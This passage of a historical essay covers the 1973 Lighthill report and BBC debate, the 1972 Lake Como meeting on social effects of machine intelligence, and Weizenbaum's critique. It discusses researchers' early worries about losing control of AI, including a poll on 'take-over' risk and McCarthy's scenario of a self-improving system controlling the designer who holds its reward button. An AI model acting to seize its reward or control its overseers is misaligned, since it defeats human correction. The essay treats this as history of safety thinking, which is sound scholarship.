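Of the four scientists whose replies the SRC printed, only Christopher Longuet-Higgins warned of harm to society. He had been a theoretical chemist before he joined Michie's department at Edinburgh to study the mind, and he mostly sided with Lighthill against his own colleagues. He thought AI was valuable mainly for what it could teach people about human thought, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for such research. In his last sentence he warned that automation developed without regard to cognitive science was "more than likely to inflict multiple injuries on human society". He did not say what the injuries would be. His warning was about technology designed without attention to human psychology, which may include machines that people cannot control, but he did not single them out.

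Sutherland treated the wilder forecasts as irrelevant to the merit of the work. He thought it would be remarkable if a handful of scientists had matched a million years of evolution in 25 years. He wanted the SRC to send young researchers to America, buy a PDP-10 and support promising individuals for five to seven years. But he advised against immediately spending a large sum such as £1 million, because much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. Needham thought "artificial intelligence" was a pernicious label for a mixed bunch of activities, and that "the sooner we forget it the better". He opposed both cutting off the subject and giving it privileged access to money.

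Michie wrote about programming languages, the need for American computers and the "considerable economic benefit" that machine intelligence could bring to Britain. He did not mention danger, even though in June 1972 he had been one of ten men who met at Lake Como to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence. He may have left the subject out because Lighthill had just used talk of superhuman machines to make researchers look foolish, and a warning about such machines would have sounded like another wild prediction. If so, his silence supports a limited version of the displacement claim, in which the fight over feasibility affected what researchers said to their funders but did not stop them from thinking about control. But a dispute about computers and grants gave him little occasion to raise the subject anyway.

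McCarthy had no SRC grant to protect, and his review went well beyond Lighthill's arguments. Under the heading "Did We Deserve It?", he wrote that Lighthill had taken his shot at AI and missed, but that this didn't prove everything in the field was all right. He thought much research suffered from what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which researchers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked or what it revealed about intelligence. The SIGART newsletter, for instance, printed computer chess tournament games as if the programs were human players whose thoughts nobody could inspect. Other researchers studied only what they could already express in mathematics. Some had invented general schemes for intelligence and published forecasts based on them, and McCarthy wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

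These criticisms concern how well the field was pursuing intelligence. McCarthy explained what AI was for and listed what was wrong with it, but he did not discuss what would happen if the field succeeded. His demand for programs whose workings people could explain would have helped anyone who wanted to control them, but his aim was to help researchers write better programs.

### The money

The SRC stopped funding Freddy, Edinburgh's assembly robot, before the report was published; Michie dated the end of the project to February 1973, two months earlier. Lighthill's survey was already circulating privately in government by then, so it could have influenced the decision. Michie is not wholly reliable on the details. His printed reply implied that Lighthill had not asked to see the robotics work when he visited Edinburgh. In 1990, however, he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see the robot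 but did not want the project's leaders to operate or explain it.

Several sources describe the wider decline in Britain. Bushell writes that money for basic AI research dried up quickly. According to Williams (2024), the university formed a new Department of Artificial Intelligence in 1974 and put Michie in a separate unit, and by 1979 the department had only four academic staff. Michie recalled that the collapse in funding had driven trained researchers abroad, and that the most gifted tended to leave first. Chilton Computing describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, until a meeting in September 1982 led to new funding under the government's Alvey program. Michie noted that even then officials avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and used "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" instead.

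Lighthill's report was not the only cause of Edinburgh's decline. The group had been falling apart before he arrived, and Longuet-Higgins resigned in 1974. In a letter of November 1982 that Agar found, Lighthill claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". That claim is hard to reconcile with a department of four. A month earlier Needham, who had supported Lighthill in 1973, had co-written a review recommending a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

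It is less clear whether the report did much damage outside Britain. Bundy (2019), in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, blamed it for a drastic reduction in funding across the world. He had arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971 and remembered the period vividly, but he was a better witness to events in Britain than in Washington. American researchers did notice the report, and in May 1973 Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten colleagues from several American institutions wrote to Flowers to protest.

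The American cuts had other causes. Funding for machine translation largely ended after a scientific panel delivered a damning report in 1966, five years before Flowers approached Lighthill. AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford depended heavily on the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had given them large sums without asking for specific results. Congress then passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the department to research with direct military relevance, because of concern during the Vietnam War that the armed forces had too much influence over universities. McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, blamed the amendment for pushing American research into short-range projects. He doubted that Lighthill had done much harm "except to the British competitive position".

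McCarthy's judgment fits what is known about the size of the field. Communications of the ACM reports that SIGART, the American society for AI researchers that published the newsletter, had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership is a poor measure of grants, and the best-known laboratories may have suffered while interest grew elsewhere. But this growth shows that Lighthill had not shut down the field, and the founders at MIT and Stanford still had the means to study control if they had wanted to.

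## What was said in the televised debate of 1973?

Soon after the SRC published his report, Lighthill argued against AI on television. He appeared in *Controversy*, a BBC series that ran from 1971 to 1975 and came from the lecture theatre of the Royal Institution in London. According to Cole (2017), a curator at the Science Museum, one speaker usually defended a contentious thesis against four to six opponents, and then audience members asked questions.

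The BBC's listing for the programme, *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, names Lighthill's three opponents as Michie, McCarthy and Richard Gregory, who had left Edinburgh and was now professor of neuropsychology at Bristol. The chemist George Porter chaired the debate.

The date of the debate is uncertain. Some accounts give 9 May 1973, while *BBC TV*, a page from AIAI, an AI institute at Edinburgh, gives June 1973 without specifying whether that was the recording or the broadcast. Both could be right, because the BBC edited the tape before showing it. However, McCarthy's notes for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), survive in a computer file dated 22 June. It is quite possible that he saved the file again six weeks after the debate, but the debate may instead have taken place later than 9 May. A recording in May and a broadcast in June or later is the simplest explanation,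 but the file's date leaves some doubt.

Di Tomaso (2021), in *How to fail and be successful*, compares the programme to a courtroom drama. Lighthill stated his case in the first half from a lectern on a raised platform, and his opponents, seated below him, tried to rebut it in the second. Di Tomaso thought their defence looked weak and that only McCarthy maintained machine intelligence was achievable in a manageable time. His account is unreliable on some details. He places Gregory at Edinburgh and says AI failed "on live television", although McCarthy later discussed the programme's editing in a letter to the BBC.

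### The mirage and the robot

The BBC told viewers that some people had predicted robots that would compete with human beings by the year 2000 and even "outstrip" them, then asked whether "these dreams" were fading. Gregory had already lectured on the same dream in the same building in January 1968, when he gave one of the Royal Institution's televised Christmas lectures for young people. His subject was a machine that can see and think, which the BBC (1968) advertised as "man's greatest dream".

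The motion called the robot a mirage, something a traveller wants and cannot reach, which implied that the robot would be welcome if anyone could build it. Turing, by contrast, had thought that many people hoped machines would never think. Anyone who dreaded the robot could have taken Lighthill's pessimism as good news, but the motion gave them no reason to ask whether their dread was justified.

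The motion was also ambiguous, because a "general-purpose robot" could mean either a single machine that people can reprogram for many jobs or one with something like the full range of human abilities. Showing that the first kind was possible would not show anything about the second. The BBC used the phrase in the title and then described Lighthill as pessimistic about giving robots "anything like a human intelligence".

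Michie's group had built at least an early attempt at a robot of the first kind. According to National Museums Scotland, which owns the last version, there were three robots called Freddy. Freddy I, made between 1969 and 1971, had a rotating platform, a video camera for recognizing objects and bump sensors. The group made an intermediate version in 1971 and developed it into Freddy II between 1973 and 1976. If those dates are right, work on the robot continued after the SRC stopped paying for it. Michie said in 2002 that the name stood for a long phrase beginning "Friendly Robot for Education, Discussion and Entertainment", but the museum has found no official record of why the robot was called Freddy.

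Freddy II's builders simplified its construction by making the table move instead of moving the arm across it. To identify a part, the program treated the features it detected in the camera image as points in a network and the relations between them as links. It then looked for a stored network with the same pattern. The group also wrote the arm's movements as general procedures that programmers could reuse in new tasks.

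Freddy's versatility was useful, and it counts against the motion if "general-purpose" means reprogrammable. But people still had to choose each new task and prepare the robot for it. If the phrase means able to do as wide a range of tasks as a human, Freddy is weak evidence against the motion, and Lighthill could have admired the robot without giving up his thesis.

### McCarthy's plan for the debate

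In his outline for the debate, as in his written review, McCarthy treated AI as a science in its own right, the study of "intellectual mechanisms". He complained that Lighthill had not recognized this view, even to refute it. He thought it should be enough to defeat Lighthill if he showed that there were real questions about such mechanisms and that experiments to answer them were worthwhile. Showing that the experiments had had some success would also help.

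By that standard, McCarthy could lose the motion even if his argument was right, because a science of intellectual mechanisms might be well worth funding though nobody could build a general-purpose robot for centuries. He was less concerned with defending the robot than with defending the field against the written report, which had questioned whether such a science existed.

His list of mechanisms included searching a tree of possibilities, telling things apart, learning and being taught. It also included ways to represent information about scenes, laws of motion and states of mind. He separated the "epistemological" part of the problem, which is what a program has to know and how to express it, from the "heuristic" part, which is how the program uses that knowledge to find an answer.

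Tree search is the clearest example of what he meant. A\*, a method from the late 1960s, finds a route by repeatedly extending the partial route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. A route that has covered 4 kilometres and seems to have 3 left scores 7, so the program extends it before one that has covered 2 and seems to have 6 left, which scores 8. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, the first complete route the program selects is the shortest. The method works for both robots and motorists. Di Tomaso points out that navigation software still uses it, and that voice assistants long relied on speech-recognition methods from the 1970s. Lighthill had underestimated what such research would yield, although neither method amounts to a general-purpose robot.

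McCarthy also answered the complaint that chess programs were useless, quoting the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess is "the drosophila of artificial intelligence". Geneticists study drosophila, the fruit fly, because it breeds quickly and is cheap to keep, and what they learn about heredity applies to other animals. McCarthy wanted to ask whether Lighthill would prefer to do genetics on elephants. The comparison is a good defence of studying easy cases, but it assumes that what makes a program good at chess will also help with other problems. That had not yet been shown in 1973, whereas the value of fruit flies to genetics was already established.

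McCarthy was cautious about the timetable. He wrote that making machines as intelligent as humans "may take a long time", and asked why anyone should say after 25 years that the field had failed. This does not fit well with Di Tomaso's impression that McCarthy promised success within a manageable time, although he may have sounded more confident in the hall than in his notes. His argument is a fair reply to someone who judges a science too early. But he did not say how much time the field should be given, or what results would persuade him that Lighthill was right, so he could have made the same argument after fifty years.

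He was less convincing when he wrote that abandoning AI would mean deciding that understanding intellectual mechanisms was impossible or not worthwhile. A research council might think it very worthwhile and still expect psychologists or engineers to make more progress than AI researchers, which was roughly Lighthill's position.

Some of the notes were jokes at Lighthill's expense. Lighthill had passed on a theory about the unconscious motives of men who build robots, and McCarthy suggested it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyze the decision to have a hydrodynamicist assess AI. He thought the British groups were doing well with weak computers, but that Britain had perhaps not yet contributed as much to the theory of AI as it had to calculus. Isaac Newton, who made that earlier contribution, had held Lighthill's chair at Cambridge.

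The outline ends with what McCarthy called "legitimate beefs against AI", where he considered whether the public had reason to complain about how researchers had spent its money. He answered with the "look ma, no hands" criticism that he also made in his written review. The outline does not list harm to the public among the complaints.

### Who decides which problems are worth solving

One line in the outline is about the relation between people and intelligent machines. McCarthy wrote that perhaps, "for the time being", only humans should decide which problems are worth solving.

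He did not explain the remark, which came between the joke about elephants and a comment on chess. It may have been a reply to the criticism that programs only solve problems that people choose for them. Lighthill had credited the programmers, not the machines, with the intelligence in the most successful programs. McCarthy could answer that a machine is not defective because it leaves the choice of problem to people, since people have good reason to want it that way. On this reading, the remark is mainly about what a program has to do to count as a success.

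McCarthy's remark can also be read as a modest recommendation about control, with people setting the goals and machines working out how to reach them. On this reading, the words "for the time being" imply that people might later let machines choose the goals too. McCarthy did not say when people should do so, or how they would know it was safe.

Even on this second reading, McCarthy's recommendation would not have satisfied Wiener. The owner of the bottle factory in Wiener's example chose the problem himself and still went bankrupt. Leaving the choice of goals to people prevents a machine from choosing its own, but it does not help them with the harder parts of control, which are stating a goal correctly and interrupting a machine that is pursuing the wrong one.

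The remark is one sentence in an outline of some twenty points. Nothing else in the outline concerns danger, jobs or the effects of success, so McCarthy evidently did not plan to make them part of his case. His notes do not show whether he used the line in the debate, and they are much weaker evidence about the other speakers.

### What the BBC left out

McCarthy afterwards watched the edited tape and wrote about it to Dominic Flessati at the BBC. The letter is dated 3 January 1973, but the computer file is dated 3 January 1974. He probably typed the old year by mistake, since the debate had not yet happened at the start of 1973.

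In the letter, McCarthy (1974) said he had expected some conflict between a scientist with a point of view and a producer who wanted a good show, but found none. He thought the editing was fair and the result representative of what people had said at the Royal Institution. He also thought the shortening was on the whole an improvement, even for scientists.

McCarthy had one "minor grumble" about how the BBC edited the debate. Lighthill had said that hydrodynamics, his own subject, was also to some extent played out, and McCarthy had replied, as a dig, that he did not identify the field of AI with his own career. The BBC cut Lighthill's statement but kept the reply, so viewers heard McCarthy make an apparently pointless remark about himself.

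McCarthy regretted the cut because it removed a way to judge Lighthill's forecasts. A scientist who knew little about AI but knew physics well could have asked whether hydrodynamics really was nearly finished. If it was not, Lighthill might be prone to thinking fields are exhausted when they are not. This is a sensible way to assess an expert in another field, but Lighthill could have been too pessimistic about fluids, which he had studied for decades, and still have been right about robots.

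The BBC also cut a scene with some glasses of water, which McCarthy had found funny. He wondered whether the cameras had failed to catch both sides of it.

Neither cut concerned danger or control. The BBC probably did not remove a long discussion of either, since McCarthy would hardly have called the tape representative if it had. But he might not have noticed if a brief question from the audience was cut, because he was interested in how the editing affected "what I had to say" and so was listening mostly for his own lines.

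### Other subjects in the same theatre

Other programmes in the *Controversy* series dealt with dangers. In one, the head of British Nuclear Fuels, Ned Franklin, defended the motion *The benefits of nuclear power outweigh the dangers*. The BBC's listing describes reactor accidents that could devastate huge areas, plutonium in "sinister hands" and waste that remains deadly for 24,000 years. Franklin's panel consisted of a member of parliament, a representative of the Union of Concerned Scientists from Boston, and the deputy director of an institute of international affairs. In *Health Hazards from Lead Pollution*, the chemist Derek Bryce-Smith argued against lead in petrol. His opponents included medical authorities on lead poisoning and representatives of the oil and lead industries.

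The BBC could have used the same theatre and much the same format to debate whether people would be able to control intelligent machines, but it would have needed a different motion and probably a different panel. Lighthill's three opponents were all professors who had worked on machine intelligence or perception, and he had just told the country's main science funder that much of this work was not worth supporting. They therefore had good reason to spend their time on whether the research was any good.

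There is an innocent explanation for the difference. Nuclear reactors and leaded petrol already existed and were exposing people to risks, whereas the general-purpose robot did not exist and could be called a mirage. Lighthill, the main speaker, had written a report on the prospects of AI rather than its dangers, and the motion followed naturally from that report. The BBC could have chosen it without ever considering the question of control. Still, the listing began with a forecast that robots might outstrip human beings in less than thirty years, and the producers asked only whether the forecast would come true.

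The audience did not have to keep to the motion. In August 1972 the anthropologists Robin Fox and Lionel Tiger used the series to argue that evolved instincts govern the social roles of men and women. Cole describes members of a women's liberation group taking over the questions, challenging the speakers' language and the values behind their science, and walking out during the closing remarks. The BBC broadcast the protest, and viewers wrote to complain about the protesters' manners. The producer defended his decision on democratic grounds, but thought it unfortunate that nobody else had contributed when "more qualified people", including sociologists and zoologists, were present.

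The format of the robot debate would therefore have allowed someone to ask what would happen if Lighthill was wrong. But the question would have been at a disadvantage because machines that escape human control were familiar from science fiction, and the BBC's listing had contrasted the humanoid robots of science fiction with robots "as a scientific proposition".

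## What did researchers say about losing control when they met in 1972?

All three of Lighthill's opponents in the BBC debate had already contributed to discussion of the question the motion left out. In June 1972 Michie and McCarthy spent five days at a conference on the social effects of machine intelligence, held at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in Italy. Gregory did not attend, but Michie had used one of Gregory's essays to show what the conference would be about.

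Historians paid the meeting almost no attention until Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructed it from Michie's papers and those of the Rockefeller Foundation, the American charity that funded it. Earlier histories had mostly described pioneers who ignored what their work might do to society, and one dissenter, Joseph Weizenbaum. Powell found only one mention of the meeting, in Margaret Boden's 2016 book *AI: Its Nature and Future*. Boden wrote that McCarthy thought it too soon to speculate and "refused to join" the others. Powell showed from the foundation's records that McCarthy attended as an expert speaker. McCarthy had doubted beforehand that the meeting would be much use, which may be how the story of his refusal started.

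### Gregory's essay

Gregory published "Social implications of intelligent machines" in a 1971 volume that Michie co-edited. Gregory had studied moral sciences at Cambridge, where Bertrand Russell taught him, and later became an experimental psychologist with an interest in engineering. The essay drew on all three subjects.

Gregory, a psychologist, pointed out that there was no agreed definition of intelligence, and he argued that the effects on society would depend greatly on the kind of intelligence the machines had. According to Powell, Gregory wanted it to be substantially different from human intelligence, to avoid the worst effects.

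Gregory took examples from the history of engineering, including the clock, the steam engine, the petrol engine and the horse-drawn bus. The bus led people to build poor housing in valleys that were difficult to drain, and the residents fell ill. Gregory argued that important effects can have origins that nobody notices. The example also shows that his subject was much wider than control, because the residents fell ill even though no driver had lost control of a bus.

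He thought the most important questions might concern the "ethics of responsibility", and he discussed at some length the prospect of a machine acting as a judge. He held that measuring outcomes couldn't settle whether a machine should do this, because the question was a moral one. Even if offenders sentenced by a machine committed fewer further crimes than those sentenced by people, it would still be unclear whether a machine should send anyone to prison, or who would answer for a wrongful sentence.

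Michie sent the essay to the Rockefeller Foundation to support his request for money. The foundation consulted outside experts, including Jacob Bronowski, then at the Salk Institute in California. Bronowski replied in June 1971 that a conference on the same theme and of the same standard certainly deserved support. The correspondence began in August 1970 and lasted almost two years.

### Who came and what they read

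Six of the ten participants worked in universities or had left them recently enough to count as academics, and nearly all were computer scientists. McCarthy and Cordell Green came from Stanford (Powell places McCarthy at MIT, which he had left ten years earlier), John Alan Robinson from Syracuse, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London, and Michie from Edinburgh. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor were now at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto. Bobrow had written the program for algebra word problems that Papert admired, and Taylor had spent five years at the Defense Department agency that funded much American AI research. Peter Will worked on industrial robots at IBM, and Takayasu Ito came from Mitsubishi Electric.

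The tenth man was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor" because he took a personal interest in the subject. Michie also insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a "bona fide member" of the conference. William Olson, who ran the villa, let her attend but grouped her with the other wives as "non-conferees". Green left her out of his outline of the discussions, so historians cannot easily tell what she contributed. Papert, Nils Nilsson and Bernard Meltzer were invited but could not come.

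Olson thought that the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers as well as "computerologists". The reading that Michie chose also stayed close to the group's own field. It included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, Gregory's essay and a new article by Weizenbaum on how computers affect society. It also included a paper by McCarthy and Patrick Hayes on how a machine could represent facts about the world, and one by Green on answering questions by proving theorems. According to Powell, neither of the last two mentions social effects.

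The papers she describes do not include Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*, which she takes as one sign that Michie drew mainly on friends and colleagues. For anyone interested in control, this was the most serious omission, because Wiener had explained how people could lose control of a machine no cleverer than themselves. The group worked out part of his argument on their own.

### The dangers they recorded

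Powell quotes six dangers from Green's unpublished outline. Two are "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" and loss of freedom as decisions pass from people to machines. A third is that "autonomous urban control networks" might disregard human values. The other three concern what people might do to one another. Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs". It might also let a democracy become a tyranny by giving it better ways to detect, persuade and coerce its citizens. Finally, countries might enter "international cut-throat competition" to develop it.

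The first two dangers can occur separately. If a city lets a program decide which school each child attends, the council has given up a decision even if every councillor could follow the program's reasoning. If councillors instead vote on each recommendation, they keep the final say, but they have little control if they cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

The following February, Michie reported in *Nature* that the group had considered how a city might gradually reach that position. His article, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), was based on lectures he gave in London in November 1972. The development would begin with the industrial control systems and data retrieval of the day and end with computer networks that ran a city's telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks, schools and hospitals. Michie expected engineers to build most of this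 "anyway", by extending conventional computing and joining separate networks together. Later they would add the ability to plan and make decisions, borrowed from robots designed for space or the deep sea. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control.

In this account, people lose control through a series of ordinary improvements. This does not require a machine with human intelligence or a machine that wants anything, so Samuel's reply to Wiener that machines have no will would not have answered the concern. Much of the loss of control comes from dependence, because a city that cannot run its hospitals without the network cannot safely switch it off.

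Powell criticizes the group for focusing on a future in which machines matched human intelligence and neglecting harms that might come sooner. This criticism fits the questionnaire that Michie gave participants on the first and last days, which asked when machines would reach the level of an adult human. It fits the urban network much less well, because the danger to the city would have remained even if Lighthill was right that general intelligence was as remote as ever.

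The questionnaire also asked whether people's intellectual and cultural life would wither, improve or stay the same, and whether there was a significant risk of an "ultimate 'take-over'". Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. About half of those who answered a question on takeover called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

The group listed one item in Green's outline as "controversial as to whether good or bad": people might merge with intelligent computing systems to form "mixed societies". Powell reads this classification as evidence of how much the group valued unrestricted research, but it may only mean that its members disagreed.

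### Programs to understand programs

Michie and his colleagues proposed to deal with incomprehensible systems mainly by building more systems. In *Nature*, Michie suggested, without giving details, procedures for auditing computer programs, research on "program-understanding programs" and on systems that understand other systems, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent machines.

People would then depend on the second program, which they might understand no better than the first. But checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as when someone confirms a factorization by multiplying the factors. A simple program that a human can read might check the work of a complicated one that no human can follow. Somebody still has to decide what the checker should look for. A checker could confirm that a traffic network had kept cars moving, as its designers intended, without revealing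 that they had forgotten about pedestrians. In Wiener's terms, auditing helps people notice in time what a machine is doing, but it helps less with stating the right purpose. The risk of urban networks that disregard human values is mostly a risk of stating the wrong purpose.

The group proposed that the state guard against political megalomaniacs by monitoring and controlling access to large databases. It also proposed that someone identify "critical links in society" where monitoring was possible. Powell credits Bobrow with the idea of government control over data. Such control might stop an ambitious private citizen or a company, but it would not stop a megalomaniac who already ran the government, and it would give him a monitoring system. It could easily lead to tyranny through "social detection", which the group had listed as a separate danger.

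Powell objects that most of the remedies were technical rather than political, and that the group identified risks but was unwilling to change the course of its research. The second objection is more serious. All the technical remedies required more work on machine intelligence or something close to it, and no one seems to have proposed leaving any machine unbuilt. Still, research on understanding programs would have been a real contribution to control if the participants had done it after the meeting.

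### McCarthy's reasons for waiting

The phrase "too early to speculate" sums up the group's caution. Powell attributes it to McCarthy, but she cites the page of Boden's book where Boden says he stayed away, so the wording is doubtful. McCarthy was certainly cautious, but he was quite willing to speculate and wanted to postpone policy instead.

McCarthy thought that people could probably make programs more intelligent than humans in every way, but that this depended on fundamental discoveries nobody had yet made, so it might take five years or five hundred. He expected that by the time people understood intelligence well enough to produce it, they would know much more about the results of using it in different ways, and could also ask the machine. In the speech he planned for Villa Serbelloni, as Powell quotes it, he wrote that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies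 much better". Green's outline contains a similar idea, that computers might filter and validate new policy proposals.

Asking the machine has the same flaw as Good's hope that a docile machine would explain how to keep it docile, because people would have to trust its answer before they knew whether it was trustworthy. McCarthy's other reason is better, since it is hard to design controls for a machine before anyone has discovered how it would work. But his own estimate of the timing weakened it. If the missing discovery might come within five years, and nobody could say what it would be, people might have very little time between learning how to build the machine and having to control it.

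McCarthy had also thought of a specific way in which control might fail. Someone might build a system that improved itself by steps its makers did not understand, with a reward button for the designer to press when it did well. It might be easier for such a machine to control the designer than to please him. Turing had not asked whether his keys for pleasure and pain would still work once the machine was cleverer than its teacher. McCarthy considered the existing work of this kind too primitive to be dangerous, and he preferred that researchers first work out how intelligence operates and then write programs accordingly.

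McCarthy's argument for waiting depended on that method succeeding. If people built a machine through understanding it, they would have the knowledge to control it at about the time they needed it. But as Powell notes, researchers largely abandoned symbolic programs for neural networks. People can build very capable networks while understanding only part of how they work, so they lack some of the knowledge McCarthy expected them to have.

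McCarthy held the same view after the meeting. In a memo saved in May 1973, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), he wrote that people would be able to keep AI from "getting out of hand" if they wanted to. He thought AI was less dangerous in this respect than nuclear or biological technology, because no one would gain from an uncontrollable machine even in a conflict. The main danger, in his view, was that "the bad guys" would use AI successfully. He thought there was little anyone could or should do yet, because the technology for controlling AI would have to rest on a better understanding of intelligence.

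The fact that nobody gains from an uncontrollable machine is reassuring only if people can recognize one before they switch it on. Reactor accidents happen even though nobody gains from them. A country racing a rival also has a reason to accept a machine it is not sure about, as the group's worry about cut-throat competition suggests. McCarthy did not mention that kind of competition in the memo.

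He was also an optimist by temperament. In January 1973 he drafted an introduction to a book about the technology people should develop over the next few decades, *Technology and the Enhancement of Man* (1973). He named human survival as the minimum goal and promised to discuss threats to it, but he expected humanity to survive "even if it doesn't pay much attention to my advice".

### The joint statement

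Others at the villa shared McCarthy's hesitation for their own reasons. Balfour wrote to Michie that he was not sure "the time is yet right" for such an exercise, and Olson heard similar doubts from the group. At the end, all of them signed a short conclusion for the foundation. They wrote that people could now see "increasingly important social consequences" following from computer science and automation, but that machine intelligence would need more time to develop "to any significant degree". They did not promise any further work.

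Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous". She attributes it to the participants' fear for their funding and their confident guesses about the future. She is right that they speculated freely while some of them doubted whether the time was right. But a person can honestly list dangers and still think it too soon to choose between policies. McCarthy gave reasons for waiting, and though they were weak, he gave much the same ones in 1973. The threat to funding in Britain is also a poor explanation for Americans whose money came from the Defense Department, or for men who worked at IBM and Xerox. Powell applies it mainly to Michie, and says further research is needed to establish how the two motives affected individual participants.

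### From responsibility to implications

In April 1971 Michie intended to call the conference "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". He wanted to discuss "very startling social repercussions", and gave as examples unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's view of their own intellects. By June 1972 the title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", and the group's terms of reference covered applications both "good" and "bad". Under the new title, researchers could discuss what would happen without discussing their own part in it or what they ought to do.

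Green's outline gave about as much room to benefits as to risks. Machine intelligence would enlarge "the mental life of the ordinary citizen", help artists, composers and writers, and make a "major (overwhelming) contribution" to people's understanding of the universe. Michie added in *Nature* that intelligent factories could restore the variety of goods that craftsmen used to make, and that amateurs might build their own houses or publish their own writing.

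Powell suggests that the threat from Lighthill helped cause this change. The Science Research Council's chairman approached Lighthill in September 1971, between Michie's first plans and the meeting. In February 1972 Michie wrote that Lighthill "should either (1) be for us, or (2) get with it", and he tried to put Lighthill in touch with American researchers. Michie was about to defend his field to its funders, so he had an obvious reason to talk about its benefits.

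When Michie settled the final agenda, he may well have been anxious about Lighthill's report without knowing what it would conclude. Powell writes that Michie already knew the report would soon move money away from his work. But Lighthill dated it July 1972, the month after the meeting, and Michie's letter reads as though he still hoped to win Lighthill over.

The new title has a simpler explanation. Gregory had already used the words "social implications" in 1971. In June of that year, three months before anyone approached Lighthill, the foundation's advisers were judging the proposed conference by Gregory's essay. The addition of benefits to the title is harder to explain this way. Lighthill may have influenced it, and so may the guests from industry, who could be expected to talk about applications. Powell herself points to a wider trend, as governments in both countries cut back on basic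 research and academics looked to companies for money.

The dispute may have kept the subject of danger out of Michie's printed reply, but he still raised it elsewhere. His warning about cities appeared in *Nature* on 23 February 1973, two months before the reply. The first reference in the article was Lighthill's report, which the council had not yet published, so Michie knew of the attack on his field when he told a large scientific audience that people might lose control of the systems they lived by. The warning takes up only part of one paragraph near the end of a six-page article about how to build intelligent programs.

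### Michie's attempts to continue

In the same article, Michie described the outline from Lake Como as an early stage of a study that would take "a number of years". He asked for £4,000 to spend two years on it with the same working party. He also wanted to hear from more experts on education and politics, which he admitted the group had treated "superficially". Balfour advised against it because the other members had shown "rather little support" for the idea.

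Michie then tried to bring the group together on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976. He could not find enough money or participants, and none of the meetings took place. By then he was corresponding on the subject mainly with Balfour, the one member of the group from outside the field. Powell found that Michie complained in these letters that the others had lost interest.

The simplest reading of the letters is that the researchers had discussed the subject for five days, concluded that it could wait, and gone back to work. A lack of money alone does not explain the failure. Edinburgh's support was collapsing in these years, but McCarthy and Green were at a well-funded American laboratory, and Bobrow and Taylor were at Xerox. The fight over feasibility does not seem to have exhausted them either, since most had little to do with Lighthill.

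Michie separated the planned Spetsai conference from his regular workshop on machine intelligence to make room for people from outside the field, as he wanted what he called "broadening influences". He invited Michael Hurst, an Oxford historian whom he also had in mind as the author of a possible book. Michie, who had left the Communist Party in the 1950s but remained a socialist, also approached the Labour politician Shirley Williams, then a government minister. In 1977 he raised social implications at a workshop in Leningrad, where he hoped for collaboration between East and West.

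He also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh covering the philosophy, social implications and practice of machine intelligence. He planned to focus the part on society on predicting how fast the field would develop. The only preliminary reading he recommended was a 1973 conference paper reporting a survey of AI researchers about future applications, which found a "strong mood of optimism". The course thus relied on the kind of measurement that Gregory thought could not settle questions of responsibility.

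## What happened when Joseph Weizenbaum asked what computers ought not to do?

In 1976, the last year for which Michie tried to arrange a second conference, Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He wrote in the book, and repeated in *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976), that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle attain. But in the book's introduction, part of which appears in *the consequences of materialist* (2021), he wrote that some acts "ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines become.

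Weizenbaum sets the feasibility question aside in that sentence, so the book is a good test of the displacement claim. If ten years of arguing with Dreyfus and Lighthill had left AI researchers able to discuss only feasibility, their replies to his "ought" should consist of claims about what computers can do.

Weizenbaum had defended Dreyfus at MIT but did not use the same kind of argument. He wrote in the book that it would be wrong to call something impossible for computers just because nobody yet knows how to make them do it. Papert had accused Dreyfus of almost exactly this mistake. A digital computer that translated ordinary prose would refute what Dreyfus wrote in 1965 but would not affect Weizenbaum's main claim.

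Weizenbaum's concern began with ELIZA, which imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into further questions. *Weizenbaum book* (Lederberg, 1976) says he was moved to write when people responded to the program as if it were an empathic companion. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) traces the worry to an earlier passage in which Weizenbaum observed that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output. He wrote that the "ultimately responsible" person constantly has to judge whether to believe the machine, much as someone conversing with ELIZA does.

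### Handing judgment to machines

Weizenbaum never reduced his case to a few steps, so Buchanan (1976) did in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. The first premise is that it is wrong to cause anyone to treat people as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe some of human experience. The conclusion is that nobody should give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy.

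The second premise is a claim about feasibility, though a narrower one than Dreyfus's. Weizenbaum argued that a computer's intelligence, however great, must always be alien in certain human affairs because its knowledge comes from a different experience of the world. This may be true, but it does not show that the machine would judge badly. A doctor who has never been pregnant can still learn from pregnant patients what they need, and a machine might learn from people about things it has not lived through.

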